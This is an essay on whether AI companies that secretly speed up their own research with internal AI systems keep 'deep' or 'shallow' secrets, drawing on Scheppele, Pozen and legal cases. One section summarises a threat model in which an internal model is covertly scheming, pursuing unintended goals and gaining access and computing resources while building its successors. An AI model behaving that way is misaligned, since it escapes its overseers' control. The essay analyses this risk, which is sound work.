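# Deep and Shallow Secrets: Unannounced AI Acceleration Inside AI Companies

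## AI research that happens out of public view

Legal and political theorists distinguish shallow secrets, which outsiders know to exist without knowing their content, from deep secrets, which outsiders do not suspect at all. They drew the distinction mainly to judge governments, but it may also apply to a newer case, in which a company uses its own artificial intelligence (AI) systems to speed up its AI development and tells nobody that the work has sped up. Such a company might be keeping an ordinary trade secret, or it might be hiding something the public had a strong claim to know about. Which of these it is doing depends partly on how AI companies work.

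A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Each system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that gets its abilities from training. During training, computers adjust the model's numerical settings for weeks or months until it does well on huge quantities of text and on practice tasks. When training ends, only the company has the working system.

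### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a company's own use of an AI system that it has not released to customers or the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give the fullest early treatment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first.

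It is partly unavoidable that a company's staff can use a model before the public, because the company first tests it and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The company finished Voice Engine, its speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, a delay that Stix and colleagues attribute to commendable caution. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found three recent unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

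Companies also have a financial reason to keep AI systems to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a system that can do part of their work may be worth more to a company used internally than sold. Selling it also lets rivals use it. Stix and colleagues even suggested that companies might reduce or stop releases while they raced to build something much more powerful. The large companies have not done that so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The more modest claim, that a company's best system at any given moment is often one the public cannot use, has held up.

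An internal system may also behave differently from the public one. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with everything. A company can connect an internal system to its own code, data and computing clusters, and can let the system change that code, including the code that trains its successors. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they were reasoning about what companies could do, with almost no public evidence of what companies did. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies often fix visible faults in public products when outsiders complain, but outsiders can't complain about a system they have never seen.

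### Automating AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, train and test other AI systems. Researchers come up with an idea, devise a test for it, build software to run experiments at scale, look for bugs and safety problems, and include the successful changes in the next model's training. A problem at any step can delay the rest, as Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which describes OpenAI's data on its own research. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave more work at every stage to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person prompting each step. The researchers rarely handed over high-level planning.

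*When AI builds itself* (2026) gives Anthropic's own account of how AI development has changed. At first, people typed code on laptops. Then chatbots produced short snippets for them to paste. Agents later began editing whole files, and they now also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage of the timeline, dated "20XX?" and labelled "closing the loop", agents would build and train models themselves.

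A company can speed up its research substantially without fully automating it. When METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, it objected that the company's argument had missed this possibility. People could still be choosing every research direction while the work between their decisions took a fraction of the time. This is also why observers disagree about how significant the current use of AI in research is. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought experts together in July 2025 to discuss the question. It reported that some observers saw the first signs of fully automated research, while others saw a mundane extension of the software tools that programmers have always used.

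### Acceleration as a multiple

Acceleration is an increase in the pace of a company's AI progress that is due to its own AI systems. It is easiest to express as a multiple:

$$a = \frac{\text{pace of progress with AI help}}{\text{pace of progress without it}}$$

A year's progress takes $12/a$ months. At $a = 1$ the AI makes no difference. At $a = 2$, usually written "2x", a year's progress takes six months, and at 3x it takes four.

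Many of the speed-up figures in circulation measure something narrower than the speed of research as a whole. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Writing code is only part of research. If it takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times as fast, the week's work takes 55% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8x. The company's speed-up is smaller if her experiments have to wait for computing power. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the eightfold figure was still informative. He calculated that if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, every standard economic model he tried implies that researchers' total output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with him, and equal code quality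 is a large assumption.

Progress without AI, the bottom of the fraction, is the harder part to measure because nobody can watch the same company do the same year's work without it. METR instead compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated how much of the difference was due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, with probably more than half of the increase due to AI and wide uncertainty. The total speedup and AI's share of it differ because a company can also move faster by buying many more chips.

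Acceleration also increases how much progress a delayed announcement hides. Suppose the announcement lag, the time between a company having a capability and the public learning of it, is six months, as it was with GPT-4. If the company is working at its old pace, the public is six months of progress behind. At twice that pace, the public is a year of progress behind by the old standard, and at four times, two years. Someone who judged an accelerating company by the products on sale and allowed for the usual gap would still underestimate how far ahead it was.

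### The feedback loop

Better AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems sooner, and the cycle repeats. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the extreme version of this cycle an "intelligence explosion". *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* (2026), an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, applied the phrase to the jump in pace that large numbers of automated researchers might bring.

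The loop is now called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but the term has more than one meaning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human involvement. RSI is already under way by OpenAI's definition, but the stricter kind had not happened at Anthropic by October 2026, since METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

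Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on whether each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the difficulty of building the next one grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company needs twelve months to build its next generation, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each is also one and a half times as hard to build as the one before, the wait shrinks from twelve months to nine and then to just under seven. If each is three times as hard, the wait grows to eighteen months and then to twenty-seven, even though research keeps getting faster.

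There are reasons to expect the difficulty to slow progress. As agents take over the easy tasks, the ones they cannot do make up more and more of the researchers' workload. Experiments also need computing power, and better software does not quickly increase the supply of chips. The experts CSET convened did not agree on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. CSET warned that new data might not settle the question, because the two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works and so can interpret the same data differently.

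METR's newer work at Anthropic leans towards acceleration. Its researchers saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. They also said that their understanding had changed several times during the investigation and that they were not confident in the result. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so nobody else can check it. This is probably the best outside evidence that the loop can continue, but it covers only one company and one year ahead.

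This dispute matters less for secrecy than it might seem, because a company that worked at 3x for one year and then stalled would still have done three years' work in that year.

### Why outsiders might care, and why a company might keep quiet

Faster progress leaves governments and the public less time to prepare for what new systems can do. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) gives an example of such preparation. People who know that an image generator can produce a photorealistic picture of anything can learn to distrust pictures, while people who don't know this are easy to fool. If the faster progress happens inside one company, it may also give that company far more power than anyone agreed to.

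Stix and colleagues describe two darker possibilities. The first is loss of control. A company's internal system might be "scheming", meaning that it covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, without the company noticing. If the company then uses that system to develop the next generation of systems, perhaps even in place of its safety researchers, the system could gain more access and computing resources as the work goes on. This could happen even at a company that was entirely open about how fast it was progressing, but secrecy makes it worse because outsiders who might have asked awkward questions in time don't know enough to ask them.

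The other possibility, an unnoticed build-up of power, depends on secrecy much more directly. A company that automated its researchers might go from having hundreds of them to having the equivalent of tens of millions. It could then pull so far ahead that competitors could not catch up, and turn its lead into economic and political power before outsiders understood what was happening. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly. They argue from incentives, since little other evidence was available in 2025. The scenario also requires a far bigger lead than a year or two at 2x would give, so its plausibility depends a good deal on whether the feedback loop sustains itself.

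Companies have their own reasons to keep faster research secret. Rivals could copy whatever sped it up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended his company's cuts to METR's report partly by saying that the details risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster", as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). Secrecy can also help with security. METR wants more openness but grants that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives it some protection from thieves. News of a speed-up may also draw the attention of regulators and legislators, and Mowshowitz responded to the findings on Anthropic by suggesting that Congress subpoena the company.

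Anthropic let METR publish its headline estimate, and OpenAI publishes its own figures, so neither company has been completely silent. But suppose one of them greatly sped up its research with its own AI, and its staff knew but the company told nobody outside. What kind of secret would that be, and would it matter?

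## Secrets known to exist and secrets nobody suspects

The distinction between deep and shallow secrets comes from *Legal Secrets* (1988), the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's study of why judges in private lawsuits make some people disclose what they know and let others keep quiet. For example, the seller of a house must tell the buyer if it has no running water for twelve hours a day, but the buyer of a large load of tobacco doesn't have to tell the seller that the blockade depressing its price is about to end.

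Scheppele defines a secret as information that one party, the secret-keeper, intentionally conceals from another, the target. She studies strategic secrets, which people keep to influence what others do or feel, and sets aside those kept simply for privacy. The same fact can be either kind of secret. A man who doesn't mention an old bankruptcy to his neighbours may just want to be left alone, but if he hides it from someone he wants to go into business with, the secret is strategic.

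She then divides secrets by what the target knows. The target of a shallow secret knows or suspects that someone is hiding something, but not what it is. The target of a deep secret doesn't know that anyone is hiding anything and has no reason to know. The legal scholar David Pozen adapts this distinction to governments in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). He gives the example of an employee whose boss held a closed-door meeting last week about her performance. If she knows about the meeting but not what people said there, the discussion is a shallow secret. If she has no idea the meeting took place, it is a deep secret, though the boss may have behaved the same way in both cases.

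A secret is also deep only if the person it is kept from has "no reason to be aware" of it. If the meeting was on a calendar that the employee could see but never checked, she had a reason to suspect something, so the secret is not deep even though it surprises her.

### The search argument

An employee who knows about the meeting can ask her boss or a colleague who was there, start looking for another job, or decide that finding out isn't worth the trouble. Scheppele argues that effort can uncover a shallow secret, so a rational person can decide whether to search. Even someone who decides against searching can protect herself. For example, a buyer who knows that the seller is withholding an inspection report can offer less for the house.

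The employee who knows nothing about the meeting can do none of this. She can't search for something she has never imagined or allow for a risk she doesn't know she is running. As Pozen puts it, the target of a perfectly deep secret can't defend herself in advance or get even afterwards, however vigilant she is. So the keeper can't reply that she accepted the risk, because she never had the chance to decide.

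Scheppele concludes that the target of a deep secret has a stronger complaint than the target of a shallow one. She also concludes that a target of a deep secret who has a plausible claim to the information has a good case that the secret amounts to fraud. She therefore treats deep secrets as presumptively unjust and holds that the law should require disclosure unless there are compelling reasons against it. She doesn't explain how to turn this principle into rules that a court could enforce.

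The argument rests on a wider theory of fair rules, in which Scheppele followed the philosopher John Rawls in asking what rules people would agree to if they didn't know which side of a dispute they would end up on. Michael Saks (1990) sets out the answer in *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, a review of her book. People would first protect themselves against disaster by requiring disclosure of any secret that could ruin someone. They would also ban deep secrets, because they would refuse to be at a secret-keeper's mercy when a lot was at stake. They would allow shallow secrets unless the target started so far behind that she had little chance of finding out. *Fairness and Secrecy* (Chamberlin and Scheppele, 1991) later gave essentially the same rules for bargaining over contracts.

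In Scheppele's theory, a secret's fairness therefore depends only partly on its depth. A secret that everyone knows exists can still be unfair if it could ruin the target, or if she has no realistic way of learning its content.

Scheppele also claimed that judges actually decide cases this way, but the evidence is weaker. She drew her cases on fraud, privacy and trade secrets from two large legal encyclopaedias, and added New York warranty cases from 1796 to 1900. She found that her theory fitted the decisions better than its main rival, which holds that judges choose whatever rule is economically efficient. The sociologist Gary Marx (1990), in *The Law's Secrets*, found this convincing on the whole, but he pointed out that she alone had interpreted the cases, and he wanted to know whether other readers, given both theories and the same cases, would reach the same result. He also doubted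 that judges' written reasons are always their real ones. The search argument doesn't depend on any of this, since it could be right about fairness even if courts often ignored it.

### The surprise party

Pozen objects that Scheppele links deep secrets with bad faith and leaves no room for benevolent ones. Pozen's counterexample is a surprise birthday party. The host deliberately conceals the plan, partly to influence what the guest of honour does, since she has to turn up in the right place at the right time. She suspects nothing, so the party is a deep secret by Scheppele's definitions, but hardly anyone would call it unjust.

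I think her theory handles the surprise party better than he allows. The guest has little claim to know about the party in advance, she can lose at most an evening, and she finds out that same night. People who had to choose the rules beforehand would surely permit surprise parties. The host's kindness doesn't explain the exception, since a family that hides a terminal diagnosis from a patient may be just as kind. The presumption against deep secrets still applies to the family, because the patient has a strong claim to know and has decisions to make that depend on the diagnosis.

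### The tobacco case

The tobacco buyer comes from a real case, *Laidlaw v. Organ*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1817. It arose at the end of the War of 1812, when a British blockade of New Orleans had left merchants with goods they couldn't sell. On the night of 18 February 1815, three men returned from the British fleet with news that negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent. One of them published the news in a handbill at eight the next morning.

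Hector Organ heard sooner. He had spent the previous evening bargaining with Francis Girault, a partner in Peter Laidlaw & Co., for 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. The brother of one of the three men had a one-third share in the profits of the deal and told Organ about the treaty early that morning. Soon after sunrise Organ went to see Girault, who asked whether there was any news that might raise the price of the tobacco. According to the firm's lawyer, Organ said nothing, and the two men closed the deal. The price then rose by 30 to 50 per cent. The firm seized the tobacco back the next day, and Organ sued.

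In *Laidlaw v. Organ*, Chief Justice John Marshall held in a few sentences that Organ had no duty to share what he knew, because it would be hard to set proper limits to such a duty where both sides could get the information equally easily. But he added that each side must avoid saying or doing anything "tending to impose upon the other", meaning anything that might mislead. The trial judge had told the jury to find for Organ. The Supreme Court thought the jury should have decided whether Organ had misled Girault, so it reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. Marx lists the case as a plain win for the silent buyer, leaving out the rule against misleading the other side and the order for a new trial.

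Girault asked about news, which suggests that he suspected there might be some, and under Scheppele's theory suspicion is enough to make a secret shallow. The news was also in town already, and anyone could read it in print a little later that morning. Organ's lawyer argued that the seller could have learned of the peace the same way Organ did, but Organ was up earlier and more alert. On that version of the facts, the theory allows Organ to keep quiet, as the court did.

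The firm's lawyer, however, said that the news was unexpected even in Washington, and that the messengers had kept it to themselves until it was too late for the seller to save himself. If he was right, Girault did not have an equal chance of finding out, and Organ should have told him. Girault's question doesn't show that he suspected the war was over, because a merchant might ask about news every morning. Whether a vague suspicion of news counts as suspecting this secret depends on how broadly one describes the secret, a problem Pozen later took up.

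The rival economic explanation also fits the case poorly. Saks describes the legal scholar Anthony Kronman's argument that courts protect information people have spent effort or money to get, since otherwise nobody would bother, but not information they come across by luck. Kronman explained *Laidlaw* as a case of protecting effort, but according to the court record, the information came as a tip from an associate whose brother had just come back from the fleet. Having such an associate could count as an investment, though that stretches the idea a good deal. The case gives some support to Marx's worry that a committed supporter of either theory could interpret the same decisions to fit it.

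The case of the house without water is much easier. A buyer who visits during the day finds running water, so she has no reason to ask whether it runs between seven in the evening and seven in the morning. The seller knows from living there that it doesn't. Because the secret is deep and the two sides don't have equal access to the information, the seller committed fraud under Scheppele's theory, as the court also found.

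### Citizens and their government

Scheppele wrote mainly about people making deals with each other. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied her distinction to governments. According to Pozen, they define a government secret as deep when officials hide its existence from citizens, and shallow when citizens know that a piece of information is secret but don't know what it is. For example, a decision is a shallow secret if people know or suspect that certain officials are considering some course of action but don't know what they decided, and a deep secret if nobody suspects that the officials are considering it at all.

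Gutmann and Thompson kept the search argument but applied it to citizens' oversight of the people who govern them, whereas Scheppele was concerned with people's ability to make a meaningful choice in a bargain. Citizens who know that a secret exists can challenge the officials who keep it and demand its release. They may fail, but the officials at least have to refuse. With a deep secret, citizens are "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers". A deep secret can also hide related facts that people would probably have come across if they had known to ask about it.

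Their version has to explain why citizens have a claim to the information. A buyer's claim comes from the deal she is about to make, but most citizens have no dealings with, say, a covert operation abroad. Pozen answers that the government acts in citizens' name, spends their taxes and gets its authority from them, so any citizen can claim a right to know, even when the secret concerns a single foreign leader. This answer is hard to apply to a private company, which doesn't get its authority from citizens in that way.

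### Congress and the president

In *Secrecy and Separated Powers* (2007), the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser used the distinction in an argument about executive privilege, the right American presidents claim to withhold information from Congress and the courts. The Constitution doesn't mention this right, but presidents say they need it to get candid advice and protect national security. Some judges and scholars would weigh the president's interest in secrecy against Congress's interest in openness in each case, and others would leave the courts out of these disputes.

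Kitrosser rejects both approaches. She concedes that the Constitution's lists of congressional and presidential powers don't settle who controls executive information. But she argues that, read as a whole, the Constitution treats secrecy as an occasional necessary evil that must remain under the people's control. The political branches may therefore keep secrets only if the secrets are shallow and "politically checkable", meaning that outsiders can do something about them. If an act of Congress gives someone the power to demand information, the president has to comply, and courts should order him to if he refuses. She thinks the open process of making such laws protects legitimate needs for secrecy well enough.

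One of Kitrosser's examples is Vice President Dick Cheney's refusal to hand over documents about how the Bush administration developed its energy policy. Public interest groups had sought them under a disclosure law. The secret was shallow because the groups knew what to ask for, but Kitrosser thinks that isn't enough if the administration can simply say no. A shallow secret in Scheppele's sense gives the people it is kept from a chance to search, and Kitrosser wants that search to have some prospect of success.

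Kitrosser's remedy is limited for deep secrets because a demand for documents has to describe them at least roughly. Congress could reach a programme it had never heard of only through a standing requirement broad enough to cover it. In Senate testimony a year later, Kitrosser (2008) put more weight on making policy itself public. She said that policy decisions should normally be public, while the executive keeps some freedom to carry them out in secret and Congress checks that it isn't using this freedom to get around the law. Pozen credits her with connecting depth to constitutional law, but notes that she used "deep" and "shallow" only as shorthand and had no theory of what makes one secret deeper than another.

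### What depth is not

A secret's depth depends on whether outsiders suspect it exists, not on how hard its keeper tries to protect it or how much she cares about it. In ordinary speech, though, a "deep secret" is usually one that somebody guards closely. In 2006 a *New York Times* editorial complained of the "deep secrecy" around the committees in which members of Congress settle the final text of laws. Pozen points out that the newspaper could complain only because it knew the committees were meeting behind closed doors, so their work was a shallow secret. A recipe in a guarded vault is also a shallow secret if everybody knows about the vault, while a casual remark can be a deep one if nobody outside the room would think to ask about it.

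The shallowest kind of secret is the open secret, whose content everyone knows but nobody in authority will confirm. Pozen's example is Stalin's Soviet Union, where people knew that certain acts could send them to a labour camp even though no published list of those acts existed. The Communist Party wanted people to know because fear made them obey, but it avoided an official list because that would have invited scrutiny and foreign criticism. Open secrets can do a great deal of harm, but not because people fail to suspect them.

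Keeping a secret doesn't require lying. Organ could keep his by staying silent, and Marshall treated misleading Girault as a separate wrong. But lies can make secrets deeper. If Girault had suspected something and Organ had told him there was no news, Girault might have stopped wondering, and a shallow secret would have become nearly deep. Pozen similarly expects government programmes that use cover stories and deception to be deeper than others.

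A refusal to confirm or deny has nearly the opposite effect. Someone who asks whether a programme exists already suspects that it might, and "we can neither confirm nor deny it" leaves her as suspicious as before. She can keep looking, so the secret stays shallow to her. Governments sometimes prefer "plausible deniability", which means planning a covert operation so that they can believably deny their part in it if someone discovers it. Their role can then stay a deep secret even after the operation becomes public.

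Ignorance is a separate case, because Scheppele's definition requires intentional concealment and people can't intentionally conceal what they don't know. A seller who inherited the house last week and has never been there at night isn't keeping the water problem secret, although the buyer is just as badly off.

The same point applies to a company that uses its own AI to speed up its research. The speed-up is hard to measure even from inside, and a company that has never estimated it isn't keeping a figure secret. The company may still be concealing facts that outsiders could use to estimate it, such as how much of the work its agents do or how quickly one internal model follows another. Some of its engineers may also have noticed that their own projects take half as long as they used to, but nobody has put these observations together. If a company avoided measuring the speed-up so that it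 would have nothing to disclose, the missing figure would not be a secret under Scheppele's definition, even though outsiders would know no more than if the company had measured the speed-up and hidden the result.

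## How deep a secret is: four measures and the level of description

Scheppele's two categories are easy to apply when one person hides one fact from another. The employee either knows about the closed-door meeting or she doesn't. But suppose a colleague lets slip that something about her came up last week. She now vaguely senses that she is missing something, and it is hard to say whether that makes the secret shallow.

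Pozen thinks secrets lie along a continuum from deep to shallow, with no sharp line between the two. At the deep end, the target has no clue that anyone is withholding anything and no possible way to find out. At the shallow end, she knows the surrounding circumstances in detail and can easily predict the secret's content and confirm it. Kitrosser had hinted at the same idea by writing of "minimally" and "very" deep secrets.

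Governments complicate matters further because they don't have a single keeper and a single target for each secret. Several offices may share a secret while other offices, legislators and citizens know nothing of it. The target may even have a weaker claim to know than the average citizen. If the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plans to kill a foreign leader, he has the most at stake, but the US government answers to Americans, not to him. So Pozen judges how deep a secret is to society as a whole, by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out.

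His running example is a CIA plot to assassinate the prime minister of another country, "Prime Minister X", which only the agency and a few White House officials have any reason to suspect. The example is plausible. A Senate committee described the CIA's leading role in several assassination plots in 1975, and in July 2009 *The New York Times* reported that the agency had made plans to kill al-Qaeda leaders, which it never carried out.

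### How many people know

One measure of a secret's depth is how many people know it exists, whether or not they know its content. When fewer people know, the secret is deeper by definition, because it is hidden from more of the community. It is also more likely to stay hidden, because fewer people might leak it, mention it carelessly or work out more of it.

Suppose the president announces that the United States will remove Prime Minister X "by any means necessary" unless he gives up power. Or suppose a newspaper reports that the government is considering covert action against a foreign leader, without naming him. Neither reveals the plot, but thousands of people now have a reason to think about it. By pooling what they know, they can list the likely methods and leaders and narrow the list down. The prime minister's intelligence service can do the same. Pozen concludes that as more people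 become aware of them, deep secrets tend to become shallow to everyone, and shallow secrets tend to stop being secrets.

He later adds an exception. An official who objects to a shallow secret can argue with many colleagues without revealing its content, but one who objects to a very deep secret has hardly anyone to argue with and may call a newspaper instead. So past a certain point, telling fewer people could make exposure more likely. The exposure would also be more sudden, since shallow secrets usually come out gradually, which gives their keepers some time to react.

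It would be hard to find out how often this happens, because a researcher would need a way to measure depth and could study only the deep secrets that had already come out. Those might be quite unlike the ones that never do.

### What sorts of people know

If only the CIA's leadership and the White House know about the plot, the secret is safe partly because intelligence officers at one agency tend to have similar backgrounds and aims, work under strong norms of secrecy, and are trained to conceal things.

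Now suppose the CIA tells several lawyers at the Department of Justice that some sort of assassination plot is in the works. The lawyers also serve the president and care about national security, but their main job is to enforce the law, and American and international law both prohibit assassinating foreign leaders. Pozen expects them to object and try to stop the plot. If they can't, they may take their arguments to other officials, who would then know about it too. Telling a few lawyers could therefore decide whether Prime Minister X lives, even if the public learns nothing.

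Pozen considers the secret less deep at this point, even though an ordinary citizen knows no more than before. His reason goes back to Scheppele's concern that the keepers of deep secrets take it upon themselves to decide for everyone else. Once people with different duties can challenge the decision or demand disclosure, the keepers no longer decide alone. This changes Scheppele's idea, because she asked what the target knew, while Pozen also asks who might act on the target's behalf. His argument works only if the lawyers really do stand in for the citizen, and a lawyer who approves whatever the CIA sends her does not.

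The same difficulty comes up with Congress. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president can notify only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of the House and Senate and of their intelligence committees. George W. Bush's administration often tried to stop the eight from sharing what they heard, even with staff who had security clearances. Pozen thinks a secret is still deep if the rest of Congress knows nothing about it and the eight can't meaningfully challenge it. It is much shallower if many members understand the gist and the eight can effectively represent them. So a secret's depth depends on more than how many kinds of people know it. He also admits that there may be no neat formula for distinguishing the relevant types of people.

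### How much they know

Gutmann and Thompson asked whether anybody knows or suspects that officials are considering some course of action. With most government secrets, some officials know the content, other people don't but could find out, and everybody else has no way of finding out, so the same secret is deep to some people and shallow to others. Pozen therefore asks how far members of the community, including their representatives, understand that someone is concealing information from them, roughly what it is, and how they could discover it.

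The US Freedom of Information Act lets almost anyone request government records, but a request, like a demand for documents from Congress, has to describe what it is after. In a 2010 blog post about Pozen's article, the National Security Archive, which works to make records of US foreign and security policy public, pointed out that people who use the Act find shallow secrets much easier to get at than deep ones.

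Outsiders can also have a general idea of what officials are withholding without any clue to a particular secret. They get this idea from notice, which is information that leads them to expect that officials are withholding a certain kind of thing. For example, the US president's rules for classifying documents are in a published order. Someone who reads the order learns almost nothing about what any classified document contains, but learns that such documents exist and how officials classify them.

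Notice prepares people for some secrets much better than for others. Americans expect their government to use undercover agents against foreign terrorists and to classify the agents' names, and they had secrets like these in mind when they accepted a system of classification. But officials can use the same system to hide activities that nobody imagined, or that people thought they had prohibited. The assassination plot is an extreme case, since anyone who looked up the law would conclude that there was probably no plot. Pozen expects illegal programmes to be deeper secrets than legal ones, other things being equal, because people assume that officials follow the law.

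### When they find out

Time affects a secret's depth indirectly, by changing how many people know, how varied they are and how much they know. A programme may be an extremely deep secret for its first two years, then a shallower one in stages as officials tell more people more about it. Whether it was a deep secret therefore depends partly on the period considered.

Pozen gives most weight to the period before officials act, because outsiders can still influence the plan then. Suppose the CIA kills Prime Minister X and the government admits it the same day (in reality, it would probably deny it). The public knows who did it and can demand an explanation, and Congress can hold hearings. Yet he thinks it would still be reasonable to call the plot a deep secret, because outsiders had no chance to object when doing so could have saved the prime minister.

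Officials sometimes have good reasons to wait, as when announcing a military raid in advance would defeat its purpose. Pozen accepts that disclosure after the event may be the best available option, but he doesn't think a well-justified delay makes the secret any shallower. As far as timing is concerned, depth depends on whether officials disclosed the plan while others could still affect it and, if not, how late they disclosed it.

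Two similar secrets can score very differently on these measures, as the Bush administration's prisons for terrorism suspects show. Guantánamo Bay and the CIA's network of secret prisons abroad, or "black sites", both kept prisoners away from outside scrutiny, but the black sites were a far deeper secret. Officials debated the use of Guantánamo widely within the administration, and the public soon learned of it. The CIA's network became public only when *The Washington Post* reported it in late 2005, perhaps four years after the CIA had set it up.

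### Pozen's definitions

Pozen calls a government secret deep if a few officials in similar positions hide its existence from everyone else, inside and outside the government, so that nobody else can find out about the information, check how the group uses it or influence that use. He calls a secret shallow if ordinary citizens know that the government is keeping something relevant from them and "have some ability to estimate its content".

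That last condition goes beyond Scheppele, for whom the target only had to know or suspect that something was hidden. If the government announced that it had a secret programme but revealed nothing else, the programme would be a shallow secret under her definition. Under his, it wouldn't be shallow, because citizens would have no basis for guessing what it was. It wouldn't be deep either, because its existence was public. Many secrets fall between deep and shallow, including programmes that officials have disclosed to the other branches of government but not to the public.

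He doesn't apply the condition about estimating strictly. When people know that certain officials met but not what they discussed, he classifies the discussion as a shallow secret even if they couldn't have anticipated some of the topics, and treats those topics only as deeper than the others. He also says that one fairly bright line remains, because the public always knows that a shallow secret exists and never knows that a deep one does. This puts him closer to Scheppele than his talk of a continuum suggests. The four measures are mostly useful for comparing secrets on the same side of that line.

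The definitions help explain why deep secrets are much more likely in the executive branch, especially in national security, where officials often have an opponent to surprise. Congress and the courts do most of their work through public hearings, trials, votes and written decisions. Congress also has rival parties, each with a reason to expose the other.

Pozen also doubts that what commentators call "secret law" is usually very deep, because officials have to tell the people who enforce a law what it is. A later article, *Secret Law* (2018), also grades cases instead of sorting them into two groups, but it does so by features that make a secret law especially objectionable or essentially harmless. Pozen's measures are meant to show only how hidden something is, whatever its content.

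### The level of description

We can apply the four measures only once we have settled what the secret is, but the same concealed act can be described broadly or narrowly. Pozen calls this the problem of specification. Hardly any secret is deep if we describe it broadly enough. If every employee knows that her boss will assess her performance at some point, none of them can be completely surprised that he held a meeting to do it. If everybody knows that the president is trying to defeat terrorists, nobody can be completely surprised by any particular means he uses.

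Conversely, almost every secret is deep if described narrowly enough, since nobody expects the exact wording of a memo. The choice of description matters especially for governments, because public laws, policies and statements relate to nearly everything officials do. A defender of a secret programme can usually find a public statement broad enough to cover it.

The atomic bomb is Pozen's clearest example. Once the United States had declared war, everyone could expect the government to be developing better weapons and to keep the details from the enemy. The project was therefore a shallow secret when described as a weapons programme. It was a deep secret when described as a programme to build a nuclear weapon, because Pozen assumes that hardly anyone outside, or at least hardly any non-expert, could have anticipated that. Officials did the same things and hid them in the same way under both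 descriptions.

Gutmann and Thompson considered the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War deep secrets. Pozen asks why they weren't shallow. Congress had declared war publicly, the president was visibly leading the war effort, and people knew he would keep some tactics secret. To the extent that the experiments were part of that effort, one could argue that the public had notice of them.

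He thinks the answer must be that the experiments were so unexpected. The technology was very new, and the decision to test it on people was "so stunning" that neither the public nor its representatives had effective notice that such a thing might be happening. He contrasts this with the president's decision to bomb certain German cities and not others, where outsiders didn't know which cities were on the list but everyone knew there was one.

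### Whether notice settles the level

Notice and social expectations are supposed to help us choose a sensible description, but Pozen says he has no categorical answer. When he argues about government secrecy in general, he chooses not to fix a level of description, because he thinks nobody could do so satisfactorily in the abstract.

The basic problem is that people have notice of something only under a particular description. Americans in 1943 had notice that their government was keeping military secrets, but not that it was testing radiation on people. Whether they had notice therefore depends on the description, and the question doesn't specify which one to use.

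Notice is more useful for comparing secrets. If a well-informed outsider in wartime listed the things her government might be hiding from her, she would include bombing targets, troop movements and new weapons, but probably not experiments on human subjects. We can conclude that the experiments were a deeper secret than the bombing targets without deciding on the one correct description of either. Since Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, such comparisons may be most of what he needs.

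The atomic bomb is a harder case because the list depends on who makes it. A nuclear physicist in 1943 might well have included a bomb, while most voters would not have. The project was therefore a much shallower secret if physicists' suspicions count than if only ordinary citizens' do. This goes back to the question of what sorts of people know. A physicist's suspicion does other citizens little good unless she can tell them or their representatives.

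Relying on expectations also makes it harder to separate a secret's depth from its content. Nobody expected the radiation experiments, partly because people didn't think their government would do something so wrong. A harmless programme using equally new technology would have been less of a shock. So a secret can count as deeper partly because it is worse, although Pozen wanted to compare secrets without judging what they conceal.

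It also follows that deep secrets are harder to keep from a cynical public. People who believe their intelligence agencies are capable of anything might put assassination on the list immediately. If that belief counts as notice, a government with a terrible reputation keeps shallower secrets than a trusted one that does the same things. Requiring a more specific reason for suspicion seems better, but then someone has to decide how specific, which is the original problem again.

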